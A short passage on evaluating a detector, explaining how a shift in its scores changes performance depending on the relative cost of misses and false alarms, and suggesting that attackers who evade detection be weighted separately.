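A fall in all the scores makes the detector perform worse at every weighting of misses against false alarms in the table. The effect of a rise depends on the weighting. If a miss is less than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should switch the detector off until someone has refitted the threshold. Between 12 and 22 times, the detector is still worth running but performs worse than before, and above 22 it performs better.

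These totals give every miss the same weight. This may understate the harm under attack, because the people with the most to gain from evading a detector may also do the most damage when they succeed. An evaluator who can separate such cases should give them their own weight and their own row in the table.
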